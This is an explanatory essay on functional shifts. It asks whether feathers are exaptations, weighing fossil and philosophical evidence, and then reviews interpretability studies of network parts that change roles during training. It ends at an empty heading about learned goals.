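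Researchers still disagree on that point. The Field Museum's *New species of dinosaur, a cousin of Velociraptor, probably glided* (2026) announced *Jian changmaensis*, a relative of *Microraptor* that lived in north-western China about 120 million years ago. O'Connor, one of its describers, said in Paul's *Velociraptor's cousin flew like a flying squirrel* that *Jian* and the other microraptors could probably glide but "probably weren't capable of true, powered flight". The new fossil adds little evidence either way. Co-describer Matt Lamanna said in Live Science's *New Velociraptor cousin was a '4-winged' dragon that hunted prey* that the team has only some bones from the shoulder and forelimb, so the idea that it glided relies on its better-known relatives.

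### Did flight begin more than once?

A more complete microraptor has added to the case that flight had separate origins. *Norellraptor barsboldi*, from north-eastern China, was 57 centimetres long and three years old when it died, according to Live Science's *Remarkably preserved feathered dinosaur discovered in China reveals new secrets*. The team that described it, led by Xuri Wang, thinks it could probably fly. They found that features linked to flight appeared in a consistently different order in microraptors than in birds. The forearm also seems to have stopped growing early in life, the opposite of what happens in modern flying birds. The team concludes that flight arose independently at least twice in Paraves, as Cockerill (2026) reports in *Discovery of Exquisite Feathered Dinosaur in China Could Rewrite The Evolution*.

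The growth evidence comes from one animal, and Wang's team say only that it "might indicate" an unusual pattern. The order of features is better evidence, and it agrees with earlier work. Dececchi and colleagues noted that *Microraptor* and later birds separately evolved a one-piece bony breastbone, a longer shoulder bone, and the alula, a small tuft of feathers on the thumb that helps a bird fly slowly. However, two lineages could have inherited simple gliding from a common ancestor and then improved it in different ways, so that the order of improvements would differ even though flight in the broad sense began only once.

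Kiat and O'Connor favour a single origin and object that earlier claims of several origins used skeletons alone. ScienceAlert's *Scientists discover an ancient pattern hidden in the feathers of birds* quotes their view that it is "impossible to assess flight potential" without looking at the feathers that form the wing. Evidence from *Norellraptor* is open to the same objection, because its bones are much better preserved than its feathers. The objection applies less well to Pei and colleagues, who included wing area and vane shape, though they had to estimate some of these measurements.

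Part of the disagreement is about what counts as flight. Kiat and colleagues use "volant" for both gliding and flapping flight, while Pei and colleagues count only the potential for powered flight. Gliding could have evolved once and powered flight several times. In that case, feathers would have begun to carry weight once, before about 160 million years ago, and powered flight would have evolved later, separately in birds and in one or two lines of dromaeosaurs. If gliding also evolved more than once, feathers were carrying weight in the bird lineage by the time of *Archaeopteryx* and in microraptors by about 120 million years ago.

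## Is the feather an exaptation?

Even if feathers arose as late as the Early Jurassic, they appeared at least 25 million years before *Archaeopteryx*, the oldest animal with good evidence of flight. That seems enough to make the feather an exaptation, a trait that now helps its bearer in a role that selection did not originally build it for. But biologists disagree about whether the word adds anything to "adaptation". The parts of a feather also appeared at different times, and not all of them are clearly older than flight.

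### The idea before it had a name

In 1859, Charles Darwin distinguished what a structure does now from how it arose. The bones of a newborn mammal's skull have not yet fused, and the gaps between them help the head pass through the birth canal. Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles have the same gaps, although they only have to break out of an egg. He concluded that the gaps had arisen through "the laws of growth" and that mammals had later taken advantage of them.

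Darwin also described organs that had changed from one use to another. *Adaptation and Exaptation*, a review of such changes, recounts his example of the swim bladder of fish, which he thought had first served for flotation and later for breathing. Biologists now think the change went the other way, with the swim bladder evolving from the lung.

Changes of use became more important to Darwin's theory in 1871, when the zoologist St George Mivart objected that natural selection could not explain the early stages of useful structures, such as a wing too small for flight. Darwin replied in the sixth edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1872) that these early stages had often served a different purpose. Stalked barnacles, for example, have two small folds of skin with sticky glands that hold their eggs in place. Darwin argued that in other barnacles these folds had become gills by growing larger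 and losing the glands.

In 1875 the German zoologist Anton Dohrn turned such cases into a general rule, the principle of the succession of functions. An organ usually has a main function and some minor ones. If a minor function becomes more valuable, it can gradually become the main one, and the organ's shape changes with it. The organ never has to pass through a useless stage, because the old function continues while the new one develops. The principle suits feathers well, since the same coat can serve for both warmth and display.

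### Gould and Vrba's definitions

By the late twentieth century, biologists were using "adaptation" in two senses. Some meant any feature that helps an organism now, and others meant only a feature that selection built for its current job. In *Exaptation*, the palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) reserved "adaptation" for the second sense. They defined an exaptation as a feature that is useful now but evolved for another use, or for no use at all, and was later co-opted. They also wanted to drop the term "preadaptation", which seemed to imply that evolution had planned ahead.

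Gould and Vrba cared most about features that began with no use. They wrote that if every exaptation had started as an adaptation for something else, they would not have written their paper, because "preadaptation" already covered that case and only needed a better name.

Gould and Vrba's first example was the feather. No one had yet found a feathered dinosaur, and they stressed that they were testing their vocabulary on a common story without vouching for it. In that story, selection first built feathers for warmth. Feathers then proved useful for catching insects, and selection for that use produced large feathers along the arm, which in turn proved useful for flight. At each stage, an adaptation for one role became an exaptation for the next.

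A co-opted structure rarely suits its new role perfectly at first, so selection for that role modifies it further. Gould and Vrba called these later changes secondary adaptations. They illustrated the difference with the black heron, an African bird that spreads its wings over shallow water like an umbrella and fishes in the shade. Its wings do not seem to differ from those of close relatives that fish in other ways, so the wing is an exaptation for shading. The posture and the nerve and muscle control behind it are adaptations for fishing.

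Gould and Vrba also wrote that if anyone found a small running dinosaur that was ancestral to birds and covered in feathers, "we will know that early feathers were exaptations, not adaptations, for flight". *Sinosauropteryx*, discovered 14 years later, nearly fit this description. It was a cousin of birds, not an ancestor, but its lineage branched off before any proposed origin of flight in dinosaurs. The discovery supported the claim that selection for flight did not produce the first feathers, but it did not support the rest of the sequence. The step in which feathered arms caught insects now looks doubtful, since *Caudipteryx* had arms too short to make a good net.

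### Does the word add anything?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), thought the concept of exaptation added very little. He argued that no function lasts forever, so every adaptation, if we go back far enough, developed from structures that had some other use or none. Every adaptation is then also an exaptation, and the distinction is empty. Dennett agreed that "preadaptation" was a terrible term and thought that replacing it could have been a sensible reform. But he rejected Gould's presentation of exaptation as an alternative to orthodox Darwinism, since Darwinians had never believed that evolution plans ahead.

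Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, a textbook on the philosophy of biology, ask why the first of many selection pressures should have a special status. An explanation of why there are so many feathers has as much reason to include flight as warmth, because both uses helped to keep feathers in existence. They therefore count a trait as an adaptation for every past use that helps to explain why it still exists. For them, the important contrast is with uses too recent to have affected evolution. Reading, for example, is very useful but is probably a side effect of older mental abilities.

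Sterelny and Griffiths could accept all the fossils and dates that Gould and Vrba would cite and still call feathers adaptations for flight. To that extent, the dispute about whether the feather is an exaptation is about how to define the terms.

Mayer (2015), in *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, raises a more practical objection. A penguin's flipper began as a dinosaur's front leg, became a wing, and then changed again for swimming, gaining solid, flattened, sharp-edged bones. Each change was an adaptation when it happened, so Mayer prefers "sequential adaptation". Mayer's main complaint is that calling a flipper an exaptation treats it as a single thing, when it is a collection of bones, muscles and behaviours whose history goes back through wings and legs.

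The critics are right that the label means almost nothing when applied to a whole organ with a long history. But it is a useful reminder that a structure's present use is poor evidence of its origin. *How the Adaptation Got its Start* (Thanukos 2009) gives a good example. Birds have hollow, air-filled bones that help them fly, but the air spaces are much older than bird flight and must have arisen for some other reason. Long-necked dinosaurs had them too, including *Sauroposeidon*, which weighed about 50 tons. Someone who had studied only living birds might conclude that the spaces evolved for flight.

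Gould and Vrba thought that biologists had missed hypotheses by not making this distinction. Female spotted hyenas have genitals that look like a male's, and clan members inspect one another's genitals when they meet. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, inferred that the female's anatomy had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested that it could instead have arisen as a by-product of high levels of male hormones and been put to use later. They did not insist that this was correct, but they complained that people had speculated about the anatomy for 2,000 years before anyone published a test of the hormones, in 1979.

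Useful side effects may also be common. *The Evolution of Exaptation, and How Exaptation Survived Dennett's Criticism* (Pievani and Sanguettoli, 2020) describes a computer study in which Barve and Wagner sampled random networks of chemical reactions that could sustain life on one particular source of carbon. The networks could typically sustain life on several other sources as well, although nothing in the set-up required it. The result does not refute Dennett, who allowed for structures that began with no use, but it suggests that such structures are more than a theoretical possibility.

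The two sides also disagree about which explanations researchers must rule out first. *Adaptationism, exaptationism, and evolutionary behavioral science* holds that researchers must test and reject explanations by adaptation before they call a trait an exaptation. Pievani and Sanguettoli cite the biologist Tecumseh Fitch for the opposite rule, that researchers should claim adaptation only after ruling out chance, developmental constraint and co-option. Neither rule helps much with feathers, because the fossils are often too sparse to reject either kind of explanation. The answer would then depend on which one a researcher had chosen as the default.

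### Five parts with different histories

Mayer's point about the flipper also applies to the feather. The table lists five parts of the feather, with the dates and first roles we can infer from fossils and from how living feathers grow.

| Part | When it appeared | Possible first roles |
|---|---|---|
| Filament | About 245 million years ago on the early date, or 200 to 175 million on the late date | Touch, warmth, display, camouflage |
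| Branching | After the first filaments and before the first vanes | Warmth, display |
| Shaft | No later than the first vanes, more than 160 million years ago | Support for a longer or stiffer feather, perhaps for display |
| Flat vane | More than 160 million years ago | Display, brooding, startling prey, or gliding if the first vaned animals could glide |
| Unequal vanes | Probably about 160 million years ago, and by 150 million at the latest | Gliding or flapping flight |

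The dates of branching and the shaft are the least certain, because palaeontologists infer them from the family tree and from how feathers grow, not from the ages of the fossils.

The usual sequence of warmth, display and flight is too coarse because it treats the feather as one structure with a single role at a time. We can infer little about the first role of one part from the first role of another. If filaments began as feelers, as Persons and Currie suggest, touch came before warmth. Display may then have appeared twice, once with coloured filaments and again with vanes, and flight became a role only with the vane or with the change in its proportions.

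A different history fits the same fossils almost as well. The filaments might have been ornaments before they were insulation, and vanes might have spread because they shaded eggs. We can be fairly sure of the order in which feather parts appeared among theropods, but not of the order in which they took on their roles.

### What a change of function has to show

The usual account holds that selection built feathers for one role and that they later took on another. This goes further than saying that feathers are older than flight. To support such a claim, researchers have to show that the structure is older than its new role, that it had an earlier role, and that selection for the earlier role built it.

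Fossils and family trees can show that a structure existed before it took on a role, unless the animal's ancestors used it for that role and then lost the ability, as the ancestors of *Caudipteryx* may have lost flight.

It is harder to show that the structure had a particular earlier role. Experiments such as those with the robotic *Caudipteryx* and the simulated *Coelophysis* show only that it could have had that role. Better evidence would be a detail that suits only one role, or a fossil of an animal that died while using the structure in that role. The brooding *Citipati* comes closest, though its arm feathers were not preserved.

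The last requirement, that selection for the earlier role built the structure, is the hardest to meet. Biologists can alter a structure in living animals and count the offspring, but they can't do this with dinosaurs. *Hyperelongate ornamental tail feathers in a new early Cretaceous enantiornithine bird* (Clark, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) lists several birds, including swallows and widowbirds, in which males bred more successfully after researchers lengthened their tails. Even these experiments show only what selection favours today, which may differ from what it favoured when the tail first grew long.

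Not every claim needs all of this evidence. A structure that is older than a role cannot have originated through selection for that role, so it is an exaptation in Gould and Vrba's sense if it is now useful in that role. Calling the change a functional shift also requires evidence of an earlier role, which the first filaments might not have had if they spread by chance. Only the claim that feathers evolved *for* warmth, or for display, needs all of the evidence.

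In the table below, "shown" means no serious alternative remains, and "likely" means the evidence favours the claim but a reasonable alternative remains. The last two rows list changes in living birds, for comparison.

| Proposed change | Is the structure older than the new role? | Did it have the earlier role? | Did selection for the earlier role build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filaments, from touch to warmth | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
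| Filaments, from warmth to display | Unknown | Likely in small theropods with dense coats | Unknown |
| Filaments and tufts, from warmth to a basis for flight feathers | Shown | Likely in small theropods, unknown in the first feathered animals | Unknown |
| Shaft, from support on the ground to support in the air | Likely | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vanes, from display, brooding or hunting to flight | Likely, but disputed | Likely, but nobody knows which role | Unknown |
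| Unequal vanes, from some other role to flight | No good evidence | No known earlier role | No known earlier role |
| Penguin wing, from flight to swimming | Shown | Shown | Likely |
| Black heron's wing, from flight to flight and shading water | Shown | Shown | Likely |

The best-supported but least specific change is that simple feathers, which existed before flight, later became the basis of flight feathers. The evidence for a change from warmth to display, which is part of the usual account, is much weaker because no fossil shows a plain coat that came before a patterned one.

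Whether vanes are an exaptation for flight is disputed. They are if the first animals that had them could not fly, as most of the biomechanical evidence suggests. If Kiat and O'Connor are right that *Caudipteryx* had flying ancestors, vanes may have begun as an adaptation for gliding or flight, and the fans of *Caudipteryx* would be the exaptation. The same fossil would then be evidence of a change of function in the opposite direction, much as Darwin's swim bladder turned out to be.

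Unequal vanes are probably a secondary adaptation. They steady a feather in moving air, and researchers have not identified any use for them on the ground. The case is incomplete because several early birds that probably flew had feathers with vane ratios below the 3:1 needed for stability. But unequal vanes are a change in the proportions of an existing structure that makes it better suited to flight, which is what Gould and Vrba meant by a secondary adaptation.

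The evidence is much stronger for the two living birds than for any dinosaur. Biologists can watch a black heron fish and compare its wings with those of its relatives, which use theirs for flight. Penguins have many flying relatives, and early fossil penguins were already flightless swimmers but less modified for swimming than later ones. Biologists can't make a similar comparison for feathers because no living animal has kept an early form of them.

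### Roles that accumulate

In most of these changes the new role probably joined the old one without replacing it. Thanukos uses the long streamers on the male barn swallow's outer tail feathers to show how one structure can have several layers of history. Feathers that already existed became useful for flight, and those in the tail helped the bird to manoeuvre. Swallows' ancestors then also began using their tails to attract mates, and mate choice lengthened the feathers beyond what helped in the air. The basic tail feather is therefore an exaptation for courtship, and its extra length is an adaptation for it.

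The swallow still steers with the same feathers, although the streamers are unwieldy in flight. A new role can therefore make a structure worse at its older one without replacing it. Tail feathers also do little to keep the bird warm, which is mainly the role of its body feathers. Roles can accumulate on a single feather or across the plumage as different feathers specialise.

A 121-million-year-old fossil bird from north-eastern China shows the second pattern. Clark and colleagues named it *Plumadraco bankoorum* and placed it among the enantiornithines, an extinct group of early birds. It weighed roughly as much as a large thrush. Short feathers covered its head, body and upper legs. One vane of its longest wing feather was four times as wide as the other, close to the ratio in living fliers such as trogons and mousebirds. Its two tail feathers were 293 millimetres long, about twice the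 length of its head and body together.

The tail feathers could not have helped the bird fly. They were narrow ribbons for most of their length, with a small paddle of barbs at the tip, so they formed no continuous surface and would have added drag. The shaft ended about halfway along each paddle, which would have let the tips flick when the bird raised and lowered its tail. Peacocks' display feathers also weaken towards the tip, and their ends flicker similarly.

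Clark and colleagues infer that the bird was a male and that it used its tail in courtship. In other early birds known from many specimens, about 40 to 60% of individuals have long tail feathers, which is consistent with one sex having them. Enantiornithines probably nested on the ground, where a female with a conspicuous tail would have attracted predators. But the sex of this specimen is unknown, and some of its wrist and ankle bones had not fused, which suggests it was still growing. Enantiornithines grew these tail feathers before they were sexually mature, so the feathers may also have had a use outside courtship, such as signalling to other members of the species.

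*Plumadraco* is good evidence that one animal had both feathers for flight and feathers that were useless for it. But it lived nearly 30 million years after *Archaeopteryx*, so it is poor evidence for the order in which those roles arose.

As feathers accumulate uses, their history becomes harder to work out, because a feather with several uses gives little indication of which came first. Gould thought that history might still leave a mark. *Biological constraints as norms in evolution* calls his view of feathers "overloading", in which new uses build on a form that an older use helped to shape, and the older use still limits what the form can become. Thanukos likewise suggests that feathers may be imperfect for flight partly because they did not begin as flight structures. If so, a modern feather could retain some trace of its first role, but nobody has yet identified one.

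## Do parts of a neural network change roles during training?

Researchers have found parts of neural networks that change roles during training. They can save a network at any moment of its training and test the copy, whereas no fossil shows a feather in the middle of changing its function. The clearest case comes from a network with only two layers, and the evidence from large language models is weaker. In several language models, researchers have instead found a behaviour that stays the same while different parts take it over.

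### Training a network and taking it apart

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. In many networks, it then outputs zero if the total is negative. Neurons form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input.

The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the network on examples and computes its error, called the loss. Gradient descent then changes every weight by a small step that lowers the loss:

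*w* ← *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *w* is a weight, *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how quickly the loss rises as the weight increases, and *η* sets the size of the step. Training repeats this update thousands or millions of times. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples.

Nobody assigns roles to a network's neurons, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each part does. A feature is a property of the input that the network has come to represent, such as fur in a photograph. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but often a particular pattern of activity across many neurons does, which is called a direction. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as the smallest set of connected parts that reproduces the network's performance on a task.

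Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Developers usually pretrain these models on a huge and varied body of text, then fine-tune the resulting weights on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network at one moment in its training. Unlike a fossil, it is complete, and researchers can run it. In an ablation, they disable one part, for example by setting its output to zero, and see what the network does worse. This shows what the part does at that checkpoint, so researchers need to repeat the ablation at several checkpoints to see whether its role changes.

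When an old part of a network contributes to a new behaviour, it may have started to compute something different. It may also compute the same thing as before while the network around it has changed. Or only the output may have changed, so that the output now uses a signal it used to ignore. All of these can be functional shifts, just as a black heron's wing gained a use in fishing without changing shape. But only in the first case would studying the finished part mislead someone about what it used to compute.

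### Neurons tuned to one kind of image

Networks that classify photographs contain neurons that respond mostly to one class, such as a single breed of dog. In the early and middle layers of a trained network, researchers can ablate these neurons with little effect on accuracy, so it was unclear why training produces them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for an answer in the first few epochs. They trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for 90 epochs and measured how selective each neuron was:

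*SI* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

Here *μ*₁ is the neuron's average activity for the class that activates it most, and *μ*₂ is its average activity for all the other classes. The score is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

Average selectivity jumped during the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers. Ablating the most selective neurons in those layers did more harm during this early phase than later, while ablating random neurons did about the same harm throughout. The pattern was weak in one of the three groups of layers. Even in the early phase, ablating random neurons did more harm than ablating selective ones, so the selective neurons were never the most important in those layers.

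The team then added a penalty for selectivity to the loss. Applying the penalty from the start lowered accuracy throughout training. When the penalty began at the fifth epoch, the network did almost as well as one trained without it, and later tests showed that starting it after one epoch also did little harm. When the team removed an early penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs.

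Ranadive and colleagues call the selective neurons in a trained network vestiges of early training. The penalty experiment is good evidence that selectivity mattered early in training, but its results are averages over whole groups of layers, so they don't show what individual neurons did later. The role of selectivity shrank, and no new role is known.

### Two strategies with a shared circuit

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) follows a change of role much more closely. They trained a network with two layers of eight attention heads to label handwritten characters. Each example had two characters with their labels, followed by a third character for the network to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

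The network could solve this in two ways. It could find the matching character in the example and copy its label (the matching strategy), or it could store each class's label in its weights during training and then pick that label from the two it is given (the memory strategy). To tell these apart, the team swapped the two labels. A network that uses matching then gives the swapped label, while one that uses memory gives the label from training.

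The network used matching at first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training examples, it used both matching and memory, and after that it used memory almost exclusively.

The matching strategy needs both layers. Heads in layer 1 attend to the previous token, so each label picks up information about the character before it. Heads in layer 2 use that information to find the label that followed the matching character, and copy it to the output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls such copying heads induction heads and defines them by their behavior on text. If B followed A earlier, they predict B when A appears again.

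During the switch to memory, the layer 1 heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. The layer 2 heads still copied whichever label they attended to, but they now attended to the label the network had learned for that character.

Singh and colleagues confirmed where the change had happened by combining parts of different checkpoints. Replacing layer 2 in each checkpoint with layer 2 from the end of training hardly changed the network's behaviour, except at the very beginning of training. When they froze layer 1 at some point in training, the network's behaviour stopped changing. So the layer 1 heads changed roles, while the layer 2 heads kept theirs as part of a new strategy. The team could not directly verify what the layer 1 heads compute after the switch, but they think the heads turn each label into a typical example of its class.

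They also tested whether a layer 2 built for one strategy could serve the other. A new network trained on examples that only matching could solve got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when they gave it the finished layer 2 from the original run. That layer might have been useful only because the original network had once used matching, so they trained another network on examples that only memory could solve and used its layer 2. This worked only if they took the layer after 9.8 million to 31.5 million examples. A layer built entirely for memory could therefore support matching, but only before it became too specialised.

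This experiment also bears on whether a finished network keeps a trace of the strategies it used earlier in training. A one-layer network can learn the memory strategy, yet the two-layer network ended up using both layers for it. Blocking one of the main routes by which layer 1 affects layer 2 cut accuracy from 98.7% to below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. This dependence looks like a remnant of matching, but it may simply be how two-layer networks learn the memory strategy, since the network that never used matching also developed a layer 2 that could work with layer 1 in this way.

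### From copying to recognising a task

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports a similar change in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt studied induction heads and function-vector heads, following individual heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models, a public family of language models. Function-vector heads carry a compact summary of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital.

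Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The team found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that copying is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism.

They also consider that these heads may do both jobs. In that case, a head would keep its old role while adding the new one, and its induction score would fall because its attention is spread over more uses. The stepping-stone idea also doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

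Another problem with the induction score is that it measures where a head attends, not what its output does. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compared attention patterns with ablation results and found mismatches in both directions. At step 512 of a Pythia model, some heads attended to the previous token but did not yet do the corresponding job. At step 1,000 of OLMo, another public model, heads that would later attend to the first token mattered before that pattern formed. An early induction score is therefore imperfect evidence of an early role, just as a vane is imperfect evidence of flight.

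Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether models need the copying stage. They trained billion-parameter models either as usual or with a loss that left out every token the model could have predicted by copying an earlier sequence, about 32% of the total. After 5,000 steps, the usual model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the altered model 13.3%. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random made almost no difference, so the drop depended on which tokens they left out.

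The altered model averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 tasks whose answers can't be copied from the prompt, close to the usual model's 20.6%. When the team kept the right answer out of the prompt's examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the usual one 15.1%. The altered model also developed function-vector heads.

Palaeontologists can't rerun evolution without the supposed first role of feathers, but this experiment did something similar with a model's training. The later ability still arose at almost the usual time. The altered model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, and the main results come from one run of each kind. The experiment also doesn't show that Yin and Steinhardt were wrong about what happened to individual heads in ordinary models. But it is good evidence that the later ability doesn't require strong copying first, even if heads that once copied often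 end up supporting it.

### The same behaviour in different parts

A behaviour can also move from one part of a network to another. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked the attention heads that make a verb agree with its subject. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, two heads in layer 15 produced almost all of this agreement early in training. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. None of the models in the study had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000, and the leading heads often changed even after the behaviour had become stable.

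*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found the same for induction in three models of about that size. The ability to copy appeared early, but the heads that did the copying changed over the rest of training. In a much smaller model, with 14 million parameters, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that induction heads kept that role throughout training. Roles may be more stable in small models, but there are too few comparisons to be sure.

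Hakimi and colleagues tracked all 1,024 attention heads of OLMo-7B as it learned facts such as which city is a country's capital. They compared 40 checkpoints with the finished model. Heads that contributed to every part of a sentence were the most stable, while those that contributed only to particular answers changed the most. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, and many heads switched back and forth between being inactive and being specialised.

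Some of this turnover may be due to the method. The study assigned a head a role if it took part in more than 10% of the relevant predictions, so a head near that cutoff could gain or lose a role after a tiny change. The last of the 40 checkpoints and the finished model shared only about a fifth of their answer-specific heads, but that checkpoint was from step 200,000 and training continued past step 650,000. The study also traced how much each head contributed to a prediction and did not ablate the heads.

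Despite these doubts, the studies of agreement and induction show that the part responsible for a behaviour in a finished model may not be the part that first produced it. Researchers tracing a behaviour's history have to search for the responsible part again at each checkpoint.

### A direction that fine-tuning put to use

Some language models, known as reasoning models, write out long solutions and often backtrack, meaning they stop partway to try another approach, typically with a word like "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether fine-tuning creates backtracking from nothing. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was fine-tuned from.

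1. They had the reasoning model solve 300 problems and used another language model to find the places where it backtracked.
2. They ran the base model on the same texts and recorded its activity in layer 10.
3. They averaged the activity at positions about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, and subtracted the average over all the texts. The difference is a direction.
4. They added this direction to the activity of each model as it wrote.

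The direction from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as a direction taken from the reasoning model itself. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Neither made the base model backtrack. Random noise made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, but much less than the base model's direction did. That direction did not work simply by making the word "Wait" more likely.

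Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed something the base model already represented. Their experiment supports the claim that the direction existed before fine-tuning and that only the reasoning model uses it to trigger backtracking. But "repurposed" implies that the direction had an earlier purpose, and nobody has identified one. The team only suggests that the direction may stand for some more abstract concept.

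The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It is active in most text, sometimes with no backtracking afterward, and the team found some backtracking without it. They studied one pair of models and describe their result as an existence proof.

### From addition to subtraction

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add on a clock with 31 hours, where 20 + 15 = 4. This task is simple enough for researchers to know what the network computes. The network first memorises its training examples, and only much later gets new sums right. By then it represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles.

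The team then fine-tuned the networks on other operations and counted the epochs until they got 90% of new examples right. The ordinary networks concentrated addition in about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. The team also made networks that spread it over about 254 neurons by evening out the size of the learning signal each neuron received.

| New operation | Starting from concentrated addition | Starting from spread-out addition | Starting from scratch |
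|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |
| Addition, then add 7 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
| Addition with the answers relabelled | 560 | 464 | 1,308 |

The last two rows come from a separate set of runs. Learning addition first cut the training needed for subtraction from 1,410 epochs to 640, but this depended on how the network had learned to add, and the spread-out networks gained nothing. Learning addition first slowed down multiplication, which took every such network between 1,800 and 2,020 epochs, compared with 1,200 from scratch.

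Subtraction combines the same angles as addition in a different way, while multiplication doesn't share this representation. The two variants of addition are the clearest examples of old features with a new readout. The network can keep its hidden layers and change only how the output uses them, which is why it learned both variants so quickly from either starting point.

Much of what looked like the reuse of addition for subtraction was the recruitment of nearly unused neurons. Each concentrated network had about 85 neurons with very little influence on the next layer. When the team removed them, the network still added correctly, but it took 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction instead of 652. A spread-out network took 1,480 epochs in the same set of runs, so the nearly unused neurons accounted for about two thirds of the concentrated network's advantage.

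Those neurons may have helped with memorising before they fell idle. When the network first fitted its training examples, the neurons' outgoing weights were nearly equal, and the concentration came only later, as the network moved from memorising to adding. But the weights could also have been similar because training had not yet changed them much, and the team did not ablate the idle neurons at that stage.

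A change of readout may matter in animals too. Animals that keep practising a task after they have mastered it sometimes learn the reversed task faster than animals that stopped earlier. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Do Mice Grok?*, suggest that the extra practice sharpens features that the reversed task can reuse. They reanalysed another team's recordings from mice and found that the brain's responses to the odours the mice had to tell apart kept growing more distinct after the behaviour had stopped improving. Their explanation for the faster reversal is based on a model, and they did not test it in the mice.

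### When pretraining lacks a feature

Reuse can't help if the new task needs something that pretraining never taught. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analysed this mathematically. In their set-up, the correct answer is a sum over *m* + 1 features:

*y* = max(0, *x*·*w*₁) + … + max(0, *x*·*w*ₘ₊₁)

Here *x* is the input and each *w* is the direction of one feature. The pretrained network has learned *m* of the features and has one spare neuron, whose weights are very small and point in a random direction. Fine-tuning has to turn the spare neuron towards the missing feature.

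A neuron turns at a speed inversely proportional to the square of the size of its weights. A neuron a hundredth the size of the others therefore turns 10,000 times faster for the same pull from the loss, and it can learn the missing feature before the old ones change. The old features keep their roles, but the output temporarily weights them differently to make up for the missing one. These output weights return to their correct values as the small neuron learns.

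Boursier and Flammarion prove that the number of examples a pretrained network needs to learn a new feature in fine-tuning does not grow with the number of features it has already learned, and that a network that starts from random weights needs more. So pretraining can help a network learn a feature that was absent from pretraining. But they assume that the network learned the old features perfectly in pretraining, that the features are all at right angles to one another, and that the output weights adapt infinitely faster than the hidden ones. Without that difference in speed, fine-tuning can change the old features substantially.

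The result is consistent with the slow learning of multiplication, because multiplication replaces the features that addition needs, while Boursier and Flammarion's task adds one feature to a set that remains useful. In both their model and the subtraction experiment, a barely used neuron acquired a new function.

### Which cases are functional shifts?

The tests for feathers were whether a structure is older than its new role, whether it had an earlier role, and whether selection for that earlier role built it. In a network, gradient descent takes the place of selection. Researchers can use checkpoints to test whether a part is older than its new role, ablations or swaps to show an earlier role, and retraining without the earlier task to find out what built the part. In the table, "shown" and "likely" mean the same as they did for feathers.

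| Part | What changed | Older than the new role? | Did it have an earlier role? | Did training for that role build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective image neurons | Became less important | No known new role | Likely | Unknown |
| Layer 1 heads in Singh's network | Changed role | Shown | Shown | Likely |
| Layer 2 heads in Singh's network | Kept their role in a new strategy | Shown | Shown | Unclear, as both strategies were developing |
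| Function-vector heads that began as induction heads | Changed role or added one | Shown | Likely | Unknown |
| Backtracking direction | Gained a new use | Shown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Addition features, for relabelled answers | Read by a new output | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Nearly unused neurons, for subtraction | Recruited | Shown | Unknown | Unknown |

The layer 1 heads are the best example of a part that changes what it computes during training. The addition features pass every test, but their own computation stayed the same.

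The answer also depends on the size of the part. Singh's circuit as a whole changed from matching to memory, but within it layer 1 changed completely while layer 2 kept doing the same job. The same problem arises with feathers, because the filament, the shaft and the vane probably have different histories.

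## Could a learned goal be traced to precursors with other roles?

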